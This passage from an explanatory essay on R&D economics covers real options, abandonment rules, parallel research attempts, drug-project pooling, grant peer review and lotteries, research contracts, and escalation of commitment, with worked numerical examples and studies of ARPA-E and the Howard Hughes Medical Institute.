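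Schwartz leaves out the option to pause and restart, arguing that delay is extremely costly when the patent's end date is fixed. Miltersen and Schwartz (2004), in *R&D Investments with Competitive Interactions*, add competition by modeling two firms that develop different drugs for the same disease, where each firm's best time to quit depends on what the other does. Competition generally makes a successful drug more likely and brings it to market sooner, but it also increases total spending and lowers the combined value of the projects.

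### When more uncertainty lowers the value

In the investment formula, higher volatility always makes the option more valuable. Arnd Huchzermeier and Christoph Loch showed in a 2001 paper in *Management Science* that this rule can fail in research and development. More uncertainty can make flexibility less valuable if the uncertainty resolves only after all the decisions have been made.

The two-stage example shows why. Suppose nobody knows exactly what customers want until the product is on sale. The pilot is then a poorer guide to whether development will pay, because some products that did well in it will disappoint and some that did badly will sell. The expected payoff after a good pilot falls from 250 to 180, and after a bad one it rises from 20 to 50. The average over both cases is still 89, but the project is now worth −10 + 0.3 × 80 = 14 instead of 35, and the right to abandon is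 worth 35 instead of 56.

Uncertainty that the pilot does resolve has the opposite effect. If the two payoffs were 285 and 5, the average would again be 89, but the project would be worth 45.5.

### Research without a market price

Option pricing in finance relies on trading, and Pindyck applies this method to the widget factory. Next year, the right to build will be worth $850 if the price of widgets rises and nothing if it falls. A trader could hold this right and sell 8.5 widgets short, which means selling borrowed widgets and buying replacements later. The combined position would be worth −$425 next year whether the price rose or fell. Because the position carries no risk, it must earn the riskless interest rate of 10%, which makes the right worth $386 today, the same as before.

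Nobody trades unfinished experiments, which Lint (2002), in *Retrospective Insights from Real Options in R&D*, regards as a fundamental problem for applying option pricing to research. To get around this, the drug company Merck used the volatility of biotechnology firms' shares, assuming that a project's risks matched those of the shares. The match is probably poor for a single early-stage project, which may fail for reasons unrelated to the rest of the industry.

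The usual reply is that a backer can calculate an option's value without a traded price by working backwards from the last decision. Pindyck shows that this leads to the same equation as option pricing, except that the backer has to choose a discount rate. Without a suitable traded asset, the backer can't work out that rate from market prices. This matters less for technical risks, such as whether an experiment will work, because they have little to do with the stock market. Investors who hold many assets can spread such risks, so they need no extra return for bearing them.

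For most research, then, valuing a real option is the same calculation as finding the best stopping rule. McDonald and Siegel's threshold is a stopping rule, and so is Schwartz's rule for abandonment. Pindyck also relates his own model, and Roberts and Weitzman's, to Weitzman's problem of the closed boxes, treating each dollar spent as a box containing an uncertain amount of progress. The options approach does add a way to value waiting for outside news, which the earlier single-project models left out. It also provides a market-based allowance for risk when the result depends on a traded asset, such as oil.

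### Choosing inputs to suit a project

In the two-stage example, the pilot is worth funding if the chance of the high payoff is above 1 in 15. Someone who wants the money therefore only has to persuade the backer that the chance is 7%, a claim that is hard to disprove. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, point out that a longer life also raises an option's value, and that firms often have no outside deadline to fix its length.

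Ordinary forecasts can be abused in the same way, so that risk is not a reason to ignore the value of being able to abandon a project. A backer can ask for the break-even probability and compare it with how often similar projects have succeeded. It also helps to have someone with no stake in the project choose the inputs.

Analysts can choose inputs in good faith and still measure the wrong risk. Lint looked back at an option valuation of a pilot plant for a new method of making iron, which the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens was studying with British Steel in the early 1990s. A conventional appraisal gave the project a negative value, but the pilot was worthwhile under the option valuation, which used past swings in coal and oil prices to measure uncertainty.

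The valuation assumed that the company would have to replace its existing plants by a fixed date, but the company kept them in good condition by improving them. The new technology also changed during development. Managers turned out to be more worried about whether the process would work at full scale than about energy prices, and past energy prices can't be used to estimate that technical risk. Lint recommends combining option models with simpler scoring methods, partly so that managers can understand the result.

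### Options that nobody gives up

Adner and Levinthal's main objection is that a staged project's flexibility comes from being able to abandon it, not from paying in instalments. In the two-stage example, the pilot is worth funding only if the backer is at least 37.5% likely to abandon the project after a bad result.

Research projects are especially hard to abandon, because failures never prove that a line of research cannot succeed, and the team may find uses for the work that nobody had in mind at the start. Adner and Levinthal add that the managers running a project and the executives comparing it with others have different incentives, so they tend to disagree about when it has failed.

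A reply in the same journal, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that persistence with failing projects occurs mostly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms, and that fixed deadlines can be a mistake because volatile returns make flexible timing valuable. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal responded that their critics had treated abandonment as only a problem of implementation and ignored what a firm gives up by making abandonment efficient. According to *Deepening the real options debate*, management researchers' use of real options theory began to stagnate after this dispute. The paper defends real options as a way to plan a sequence of decisions, and argues that such plans can allow for organisational constraints and behavioural biases.

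Setting strict criteria for abandonment in advance makes the option to abandon more credible but can waste unexpected discoveries. In the example with a second version, a backer who had fixed the rule before anyone thought of that version would stop after a bad pilot and give up a gain of 10. One way to limit this loss is to end the original project as planned and let the team propose the new idea separately. The team then has to justify the new idea's remaining costs and cannot use it merely to keep the old project going.

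## Dividing a budget across risky projects

A funder with several promising lines of research also has to decide how much to spend on each. The standard rule is to divide the money so that the last pound spent on each funded line has the same expected return. If the last pound had a higher expected return on one line than on another, moving money to the first line would raise the total expected return. A line gets nothing if its first pound would have a lower expected return than the last pound spent on the funded lines.

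Suppose a funder has £60 million for two lines of research. Spending £$a$ million on the first has an expected return of £$(4a - 0.03a^2)$ million, and spending £$b$ million on the second has an expected return of £$(2b - 0.01b^2)$ million. The last pound spent earns £$(4 - 0.06a)$ on the first line and £$(2 - 0.02b)$ on the second. Both equal £1.60 when the first line gets £40 million and the second gets £20 million, for a total return of £148 million. At that split, the first line earns £2.80 per pound on average and the second only £1.80, so a funder who compared averages might move everything to the first line, which would reduce the total to £132 million.

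The rule works only if returns diminish as spending grows. If the first small amount spent on a project achieves nothing, as in Radner and Stiglitz's result about information, dividing the money evenly may leave every project with too little to achieve anything.

### Why research differs from a financial portfolio

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that when several teams pursue the same research goal, society gains mainly from the best result. A manufacturer, for example, wants only the best available technique, and a second team that makes the same discovery adds little except confirmation. In a share portfolio, by contrast, the returns add up, so a gain on one share is worth as much whether or not the others rise.

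When only the best result counts, variance can be an advantage. Two projects that each yield 50 for certain have a best result of 50. Two independent projects that each yield 0 or 100 with equal probability also average 50 each, but their best result averages 75, because both fail only a quarter of the time. If the risky projects always succeed or fail together, the best result averages 50 again. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the best result is always 100. An investor who receives the sum of the two returns would get 100 on average in every case, so a cautious one would be content with the safe pair.

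Variance helps only if the funder can discard the poor results. A ministry that funds work on ten different diseases can use every success, so its returns add up much as an investor's do.

### Parallel attempts at one result

Suppose a result is worth 100, each attempt costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and all the attempts have to start at once. If they are independent, the $n$-th attempt matters only when the other $n-1$ fail, so it adds

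$$100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}.$$

The seventh attempt adds 5.2 and the eighth adds 4.2, so the funder should pay for seven. Together, the seven attempts have a 79% chance of producing at least one success and an expected gain of 44.

Now suppose that every attempt uses the same approach, which is workable with probability 0.5. If it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4; if not, they all fail. Any single attempt still has a 0.2 chance of success, but the $n$-th now adds an expected $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^{\,n-1}$. The funder should pay for only three, for an expected gain of 24.

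| Attempt | Value added if attempts are independent | Value added if all share one approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 3rd | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 7th | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 8th | 4.2 | 0.6 |

A correlation of only 0.25 between any two attempts here cuts the best number of attempts to fund by more than half. A funder who wrongly assumed independence and paid for seven would have an expected gain of 14 instead of 24.

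A second approach, equally promising and unrelated to the first, would raise the best expected gain from 24 to 34, which comes from making two attempts on each. Even a less promising approach can be worth adding. After three attempts on the first approach, a fourth adds 4.3, which is less than its cost. An attempt on an unrelated approach with only a 0.1 chance of success adds 6.1, because there is a 61% chance that the first three will all fail.

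Making the attempts one at a time costs less, because the first success ends the spending. With independent attempts, a funder who kept trying until one succeeded would spend 25 on average, for an average net gain of 75, compared with a net gain of 44 from seven attempts at once. Parallel attempts therefore make sense mainly when delay would cause a large loss. The American atomic bomb programme is an extreme case. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that the programme began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

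Richard Nelson studied the problem for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concludes that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. In an example Nelson published in 1961, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. It builds one or more prototypes, each costing $10 million and taking 20 months, and then completes one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one. Each prototype has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Any other design needs another $100 million and 50 months.

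| Plan | Expected cost, $ million | Expected months | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option in the last row, which is to build another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. That option is the best plan in the table if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

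A funder can also combine the two methods by running attempts in batches. Scherer simulated a search in which each trial had a 1% chance of success. Splitting the trials into two yearly batches was much more profitable than running them all at once, but three or four batches added little. In one case, the best single-batch plan ran 108 trials and had a 66% chance of success, while the best two-batch plan ran up to 174 trials and had an 83% chance.

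### Competing teams and the division of labour

A funder who controls every attempt can choose different approaches, but competing teams have less reason to do so. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams choose projects, and the team with the better result takes the whole reward. A team that moves away from its rival's approach raises the chance that one will succeed if the other fails. Society benefits, but some of the benefit goes to the rival, so the teams choose projects that are too similar.

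For example, suppose one method works with probability 0.5 and an unrelated one with probability 0.2, and any team using a method that works will succeed. Society does best with one team on each method, which gives a 60% chance that at least one team succeeds. But a team that joins its rival on the better method has a 25% chance of winning the prize, because the two teams are equally likely to finish first, compared with 15% if it uses the other method. Both teams therefore choose the better method, and the chance of success falls to 50%.

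Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competition often leads to too much risk. Suppose a rival's result will fall between 4 and 5, and a team widens its own range from 4–5 to 3–6. The rival will now sometimes lose with a result near 5 and sometimes win with one near 4. The rival loses more in the first case than it gains in the second, and the team ignores that loss when it takes the risk.

These results come from a model with two identical teams, and other models give different results. *The road not taken* derives conditions under which competing firms duplicate one another's approaches too much, too little or the right amount. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study the choice of problem rather than method, and find that competition draws too many resources to the problems with the highest returns.

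Philosophers of science have been more optimistic about competition. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that if every scientist chose the method most likely to be right, nobody would try the others. He argued that the desire for credit can produce a better division of labour. In 2003 Michael Strevens argued that the priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, suits problems where a second success adds little.

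Suppose one method is right with probability 0.6, a rival method with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.1, and each scientist using the right method has a 50% chance of success. If nine scientists all use the first method, the chance that anyone succeeds is 60%. Putting five on the first method and four on the second raises this to 86%, the highest possible. If each scientist instead chooses the method that offers the best chance of being first, they split six and three, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 85%. They slightly overcrowd the leading method because each scientist considers the average chance of credit there rather than how much one more person adds to the chance that anyone succeeds.

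Competition works well in this example because crowding quickly reduces each scientist's chance of being first. It works badly when there are two teams and both would succeed or fail together on the same method, because a team that joins its rival on a promising method still has half of a good chance of being first. Kitcher's argument also requires scientists to know roughly how many others are using each method.

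### Pooling drug projects

Few investors can afford to fund enough drug development projects to diversify their risk. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques*, propose a very large fund that would hold many projects at once and borrow much of its money. In their simplest example, a project costs $200 million, takes ten years and has a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $12.3 billion at the end. The expected return is 11.9% a year, but an investor in one project has a 95% chance of losing the whole investment.

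A $30 billion fund could hold 150 such projects. If their outcomes are independent, the fund has a 99.95% chance of at least one success, and the standard deviation of its annual return is 35%, compared with 423% for a single project. It also has a 99.6% chance of at least two successes, which would be enough to repay $24.6 billion of bonds. The fund could therefore borrow from pension funds and insurers that would not finance a single project, even though pooling doesn't make any drug more likely to work.

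This example depends heavily on the projects being independent, as Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. If their returns had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the fund's standard deviation would be about 192%, roughly the same as for five independent projects, and adding more projects would barely reduce it. Projects can also share a serious risk when their average correlation is tiny. For example, a shared problem might have a 10% chance of stopping all 150 projects, while each project's overall chance of success stays at 5%. The correlation between any two projects' outcomes would then be below 0.01, but the bonds would default about 10% of the time instead of 0.4%.

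Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, simulated a smaller fund with 23 rare-disease projects. When they raised the correlation between projects from 0 to 0.4, shareholders' expected annual return fell from 11.9% to 10.3%, and their chance of losing money rose from 11% to 24%. The default rate on the riskier bonds rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. These effects are fairly mild, partly because each project had about a 29% chance of passing the second phase of human trials, which made total failure unlikely. Lo and Siah used 0.2 as their main estimate of the correlation but found no historical estimates to support it.

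In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) examined development records for 47,546 drugs aimed at only 3,464 biological targets, the molecules that drugs act on. They found that drugs with the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Developers have increasingly crowded onto popular targets, but the number of targets has also grown, and on balance the average correlation between two drugs seems to have fallen. A random portfolio of 20 drugs had less than a 1% chance of producing no approvals, compared with 79% for a single drug. Portfolios that took every drug for a few targets had a worse ratio of return to risk in every year studied.

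Conter and Ion also report that moving from one drug to 20 nearly doubled the average number of approvals per billion dollars, from 0.57 to 1.05. The increase is probably an effect of averaging ratios, since pooling drugs does not by itself change how many succeed or what their trials cost.

Projects can also fail together because their backers run out of money. Drug developers now take more scientific risk. In trials that began in 2023, 65% of the drugs had targets with no previously approved drug, up from 32% in 1993. The 20 largest companies cut their share of first-phase trials from 28% in 2003 to 11% in 2023, leaving more of this work to sponsors with less secure funding. Lack of money accounted for 7.8% of terminated trials in 2023, up from 2.2% in 2000, and these terminations were more common when stock markets were volatile. A fund with long-term borrowing might protect its projects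 from this kind of failure.

Fernandez and colleagues cite a study in which venture capital funds' returns peaked between $100 million and $250 million of assets and declined above $500 million. Experience with the pooled model is limited and mixed. Shukla, Tendler and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Targets, Financial Creativity*, present the drug company BridgeBio as a successful example, but Lo, one of the paper's authors, co-founded BridgeBio. Centessa Pharmaceuticals followed the idea more closely by combining ten companies working on largely unrelated diseases, but according to *Curious cases of financial engineering in biotech*, this did not work.

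### Caution in peer review

Public funders usually ask outside experts to score each proposal, then fund those with the highest average scores. Averaging can penalise risky proposals. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.7 and loses to one with three scores of 4, even though the first may be more likely to produce an exceptional result. Scoring proposals separately also ignores correlation between them, so the ten best-scoring proposals may all depend on the same assumption.

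*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reviews the evidence on peer review. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were biased against more novel proposals. Studies disagree about how well scores predict results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that better-scored grants from the US National Institutes of Health led to more publications and citations. Ferric Fang and colleagues later examined the same data and found that scores predicted performance only among the very best-scored grants.

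### Individual discretion at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds high-risk energy technology, collects outside reviews but lets a program director decide which proposals to recommend. Goldstein and Kearney used its records of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 to compare the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if ARPA-E had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores.

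When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to choose the one reviewers disagreed on more. A one-point increase in the standard deviation of the scores, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 14-percentage-point increase in the chance of selection. Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer did not seem to deter them. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score remained.

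Unlike reviewers who see only a few proposals, directors can also consider how proposals fit together. In interviews, ARPA-E staff described choosing a mix of technical approaches to raise the chance that at least one would meet a program's target. A battery program, for instance, funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. Directors can also end a project early, which makes a risky choice less expensive.

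The projects that directors selected despite low average scores did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress. But this is weak evidence that discretion does not worsen results. The estimated difference in the chance of producing a publication was −5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −20 to +9. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, and a few years of publications and patents are a poor guide to whether a technology will transform the energy system.

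### Partial lotteries

Some funders use reviewers to remove weak proposals and then choose among the rest at random. Supporters argue that reviewers cannot reliably rank proposals near the funding line. Nicholas Graves and colleagues tested this in 2011 by resampling reviewers' scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. In the resamples, 9% of the proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and the other 29% won or lost depending on chance variation in the scores. If a panel can't tell which of those 29% are better, choosing among them by lottery does little to lower the quality of funded research and saves the panel's time.

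In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a later survey of applicants, 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grants. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have also tried lotteries. These trials show that lotteries are practical, but they have not yet shown that lotteries lead to better research.

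A lottery prevents reviewers from rejecting risky proposals at the last stage, but it doesn't favour those proposals, and a cautious panel may already have removed them. It also doesn't account for correlation between projects, so a funder who wants several approaches should hold a separate draw for each.

### Funding bars

A large philanthropic funder can apply the equal-returns rule by setting a bar, a minimum expected benefit per pound. Each programme officer funds whatever exceeds it, and the funder adjusts the bar so that the budget covers those grants. GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, expresses its bar as a multiple of the benefit of giving cash directly to very poor people. In 2022, when it expected less money than it had planned for, it raised the bar from eight times that benefit to ten.

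A bar also helps a funder decide which proposals to investigate, much as a reservation price does. Suppose the bar is 10 units of benefit per pound, and a £1 million proposal has a 10% chance of being worth 14 units per pound and is otherwise below the bar. Investigating it has an expected gain of 0.1 × 4 × 1 million = 400,000 units, which at 10 units per pound justifies spending up to £40,000. If the investigation costs exactly £40,000, the proposal's reservation price is 10. If the bar rises to 12, the proposal is worth investigating only if that costs less than about £17,000.

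But a bar can mislead programme officers when only the best result counts. Suppose the bar is a return of at least 2 per unit spent. Each of the independent attempts that cost 5 has an expected return of 20 on its own, or 4 per unit, so officers who judged them separately would approve any number of them. The fourth attempt adds 10.2, which just clears the bar, but the fifth adds only 8.2, or 1.6 per unit. The funder should therefore stop at four, which requires someone to judge each proposal by what it adds to those already funded.

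## Why people and institutions stop projects too late or too early

The stopping rules so far assume that whoever decides knows how the work is going and wants the best result for the money. In practice, the researcher usually knows this, but someone else pays. If the researcher's salary and staff depend on the project, the researcher has a reason to continue it after the evidence has turned against it. The funder can announce a deadline, but will probably pay for one more month if that looks worth the cost when the deadline arrives, and the researcher knows this.

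This conflict can make projects run too long, but *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) shows that it can also make funding stop too soon.

### How hidden information shortens projects

Bergemann and Hege's model resembles the monthly example of a project that may not be viable, except that an entrepreneur with no savings controls an investor's money and can divert it to private uses. Diverting the money also keeps the project going, because a month without work provides no evidence about whether it is viable.

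A simplified version based on the monthly example shows why this shortens the project. With a monthly cost of 1 and a prize of 80, a team spending its own money should stop after 19 failures. If an investor provides the money, the entrepreneur's share of the expected prize must be at least 1 even in the last month of funding, or the entrepreneur would gain more by diverting the money. The investor's share must also be at least 1, to cover the cost. The month's expected prize must therefore be at least 2 instead of 1. After 11 failures it is too low, so the investor stops funding the project, even though it was worth continuing for up to eight more months.

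In earlier months, the entrepreneur also wants compensation for the funding that success would cut off. If the entrepreneur diverts the money and the investor can see it, both know that the project's prospects are unchanged, and the entrepreneur can ask for the same funding again. The investor responds by releasing money more slowly as the prospects worsen, which makes prolonging the project less attractive.

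If the investor can't see how the entrepreneur uses the money, each month without success makes the investor more pessimistic, whether or not anyone did the work. Funding therefore ends at a definite date, which works like a commitment to stop. But an entrepreneur who has secretly diverted money knows that the project is more promising than the investor believes, and the investor has to pay more to discourage diversion. The 2005 published version treats the choice between close and distant supervision as a trade-off between these two effects. Funding stops too early under both kinds of supervision.

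*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adds a second piece of private information, the researcher's ability. More able researchers should not always persist longer. In the monthly example with a prize of 40, a researcher whose monthly probability of success on a viable project is 0.06 should stop after six failures. The number of failures rises to eleven when that probability is 0.1, then falls to nine when it is 0.2. The most able researcher gains more from each month of work, but each failure is also stronger evidence that the project is not viable.

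Halac and colleagues find that a funder who can observe neither ability nor effort does best by offering two contracts. The one meant for able researchers runs for the right length of time, but the one meant for less able researchers usually ends too early. The funder shortens the second contract because an able researcher could take it and be paid more than the work requires, and a longer contract would be more tempting. If the funder could observe either ability or effort, both contracts would run for the right length of time. They also find that the bonus for success in the less able researcher's contract should rise over time, because a researcher who has failed for months needs a larger reward to keep trying.

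These results depend on the details of the contract. In *Learning from Failures*, a funder may do better by letting experiments run too long, because the extra time reduces what it must pay researchers for their private information. So theory doesn't show that hidden information always shortens projects. Bergemann and Hege also assume that the investor must expect to recover each payment. That condition doesn't apply to a public agency or to a manager whose firm has already raised the money.

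### Tolerating early failure

Strict stopping can also change which projects researchers attempt. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can use a conventional method or try a new one over two periods. Suppose the conventional method succeeds 65% of the time, and the new one is equally likely to work every time or never. Using the conventional method twice averages 1.30 successes. Trying the new method first, and returning to the conventional one if it fails, averages 1.33, so a funder who wants the most successes should prefer it.

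Now suppose the funder dismisses anyone who fails in the first period and pays a fixed bonus for each success. The worker would then average 1.07 successes with the conventional method and 1.00 with the new one. The threat of dismissal therefore leads the worker to choose the conventional method, even though the funder wanted the new one tried.

Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds may earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The threat of dismissal has an ambiguous effect in his model because it can discourage exploration but also discourages idleness.

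In the example, the worker should abandon the new method after one failure, and can do so without losing the job. Funders who support a person or a laboratory for a long period can therefore be strict about ending failed lines of research without discouraging ambitious ones.

A laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso supports the prediction about pay. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand under one of three pay schemes. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure ended up at the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary performance pay.

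### Howard Hughes investigators

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for the same effect among American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction. If it drops them, it funds them for two more years while they look for other support. A typical National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

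The institute's first review is lenient. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's achievements predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first. This pattern is close to Manso's contract, in which early results matter less than later ones.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended largely on NIH grants. They removed scientists with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled the investigators', then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

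| Outcome | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | +55% |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | +35% |

The last row comes from a comparison without the before-and-after adjustment. The investigators also moved to newer topics, and the keywords on their papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work. Their output did not exceed the comparison group's until four or five years after appointment, so a funder who judged them after three years would have seen no benefit.

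Selection is the main problem with the study. The institute chose these scientists because it expected them to do well, and Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the nominees it narrowly rejected. Their method removes fixed differences between scientists and adjusts for past success, but it can't adjust for promise that only the selection panel could see. The increase in poorly cited papers is some evidence against a pure selection effect, since a panel choosing only for future success would have no reason to pick people about to publish more failures. But the same pattern could appear if the panel was good at spotting scientists who were ready to take risks.

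The investigators also had more money than NIH-funded scientists and did not publish more papers per dollar. The programme combines long appointments with freedom, detailed feedback and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from tolerating failure.

### Biotech firms with a single drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, found the opposite error in drug development. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002 and compared established companies with young firms that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The young firms usually had only one or two candidates.

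A manager deciding whether to begin a second-phase trial should compare the trial's expected payoff with the drug's value if development stops. If success is worth 100, the trial costs 20, and stopping is worth 5, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 25%. A manager who also values keeping their job at 10 will go ahead when the chance is as low as 15%. At an established company, the executives who decide have other drugs to choose from and little reason to protect any one of them.

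| | Established companies | All young firms | Young firms with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-phase drugs that moved to the second phase within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Second-phase patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Second-phase drugs that moved to the third phase within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Young firms might have had worse drugs, which would explain their poor results but not why they advanced more of those drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, finds that established companies were more innovative than newer biotech firms, even after allowing for company size and for which drugs each firm chose to test.

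A firm with nothing else to develop also has a good reason to persist longer, like the researcher in the earlier example who has trouble finding new projects. That reason is weaker for firms with plenty of cash, which could have bought another drug or returned the money to shareholders. Yet these firms advanced the most drugs and had the worst results. Firms with little cash had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial, and this requirement seems to have stopped some of the weakest projects. Guedj and Scharfstein can't distinguish managers who were protecting their jobs from managers who sincerely overrated their drugs, since both would act the same way.

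### Escalation of commitment

People also persist when they have no salary to protect. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for continued investment in a failing course of action. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played an executive dividing $20 million of research money between a company's two divisions. Students who had chosen one division for an earlier round of funding, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million. Students who were told that somebody else had made the same choice gave it about $9 million.

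In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether past spending affects decisions to continue a project. They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, although a rival had begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 85% of respondents said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When it had spent nothing, 17% said they would spend the $1 million. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season.

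In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland pointed out a flaw in the aircraft question. A project that has used 90% of its budget is also nearly finished, and having little work left is a good reason to continue. When they varied money spent and progress separately, progress affected people's choices but money spent did not.

Later attempts to reproduce these effects have had mixed results. In 1993 J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of Staw's effect in marketing decisions. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues asked people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. People were somewhat more willing to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A 2007 study by Daniel Friedman and colleagues used a task closer to research, a computer game in which players dug for treasure on one island and could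 pay to move to another. If sunk costs mattered, players who had paid more to reach an island should have stayed longer, but the effect was small and erratic.

People also stop projects too early. Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set a mental budget for a project and stop when they reach it. In his experiments, participants often refused to spend more once total spending exceeded their budget or the expected return, even when the remaining benefit was greater than the remaining cost. Abandoning the £5 million project in the introduction would be the same error.

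There is good evidence that people sometimes keep investing in failing projects, but weaker evidence that past spending is usually the cause. Feeling responsible for the original choice, being close to completion and having believed in the project from the start may all matter more.

### Criteria fixed in advance and new decision-makers

In 1997, William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested ways to reduce escalation. They gave managers a business case about a new product that was losing money and asked whether to withdraw it. Many chose to keep it. Fewer did so when they had committed to a predetermined stopping rule before the launch, or when a new person made the decision.

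Itamar Simonson and Staw had reached a similar result in 1992. Participants put less money into a failing product if they had first set minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy. They also put in less if they were judged on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out.

Real firms also provide evidence on new decision-makers. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers had left. But the departures were not random, and a new manager has a selfish reason to declare losses early, because the predecessor will take the blame.

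Replacing the decision-maker may not help if the replacement shares the original optimism. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin found in 2006 that managers discounted bad news about a product more because of their initial optimism about it than because they had been involved in launching it. A better choice may be someone who sees the current evidence before hearing the original case for the project.

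In all these laboratory studies, the researchers designed the product or investment to fail, so anything that made people more willing to stop counted as an improvement. A rule that ended every project at the first disappointment would have scored very well. The experiments show that advance criteria can reduce escalation, but they did not measure how many good projects such criteria would end by mistake.

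### Active management at ARPA-E

At ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, program directors can end projects as well as choose them. They review each project every quarter and rate it green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed important ones and may not recover.

ARPA-E program directors rarely ended projects early. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that 25 of 440 completed projects, about 6%, stopped early. On average, directors extended a project by half a year and added $0.2 million to an initial award of $2.3 million. All but three of the projects that ended early had a red rating in their last quarter, so most terminations followed poor results.

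ARPA-E had no fixed rule for stopping projects, such as ending any project rated red for two quarters in a row. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some projects that such a rule would have ended recovered and ran to their full term. But the ratings depend on milestones that directors can change, and at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The records do not show whether these changes were sensible responses to what teams had learned or ways to avoid admitting failure.

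Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that directors changed timelines more often than budgets, and responded more to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that directors had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. That suggests the directors chose weaker projects to cut, although the disruption may also have reduced output. Nobody can observe what the shortened projects would have produced with their original time and money.

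### Stopping for reasons other than evidence

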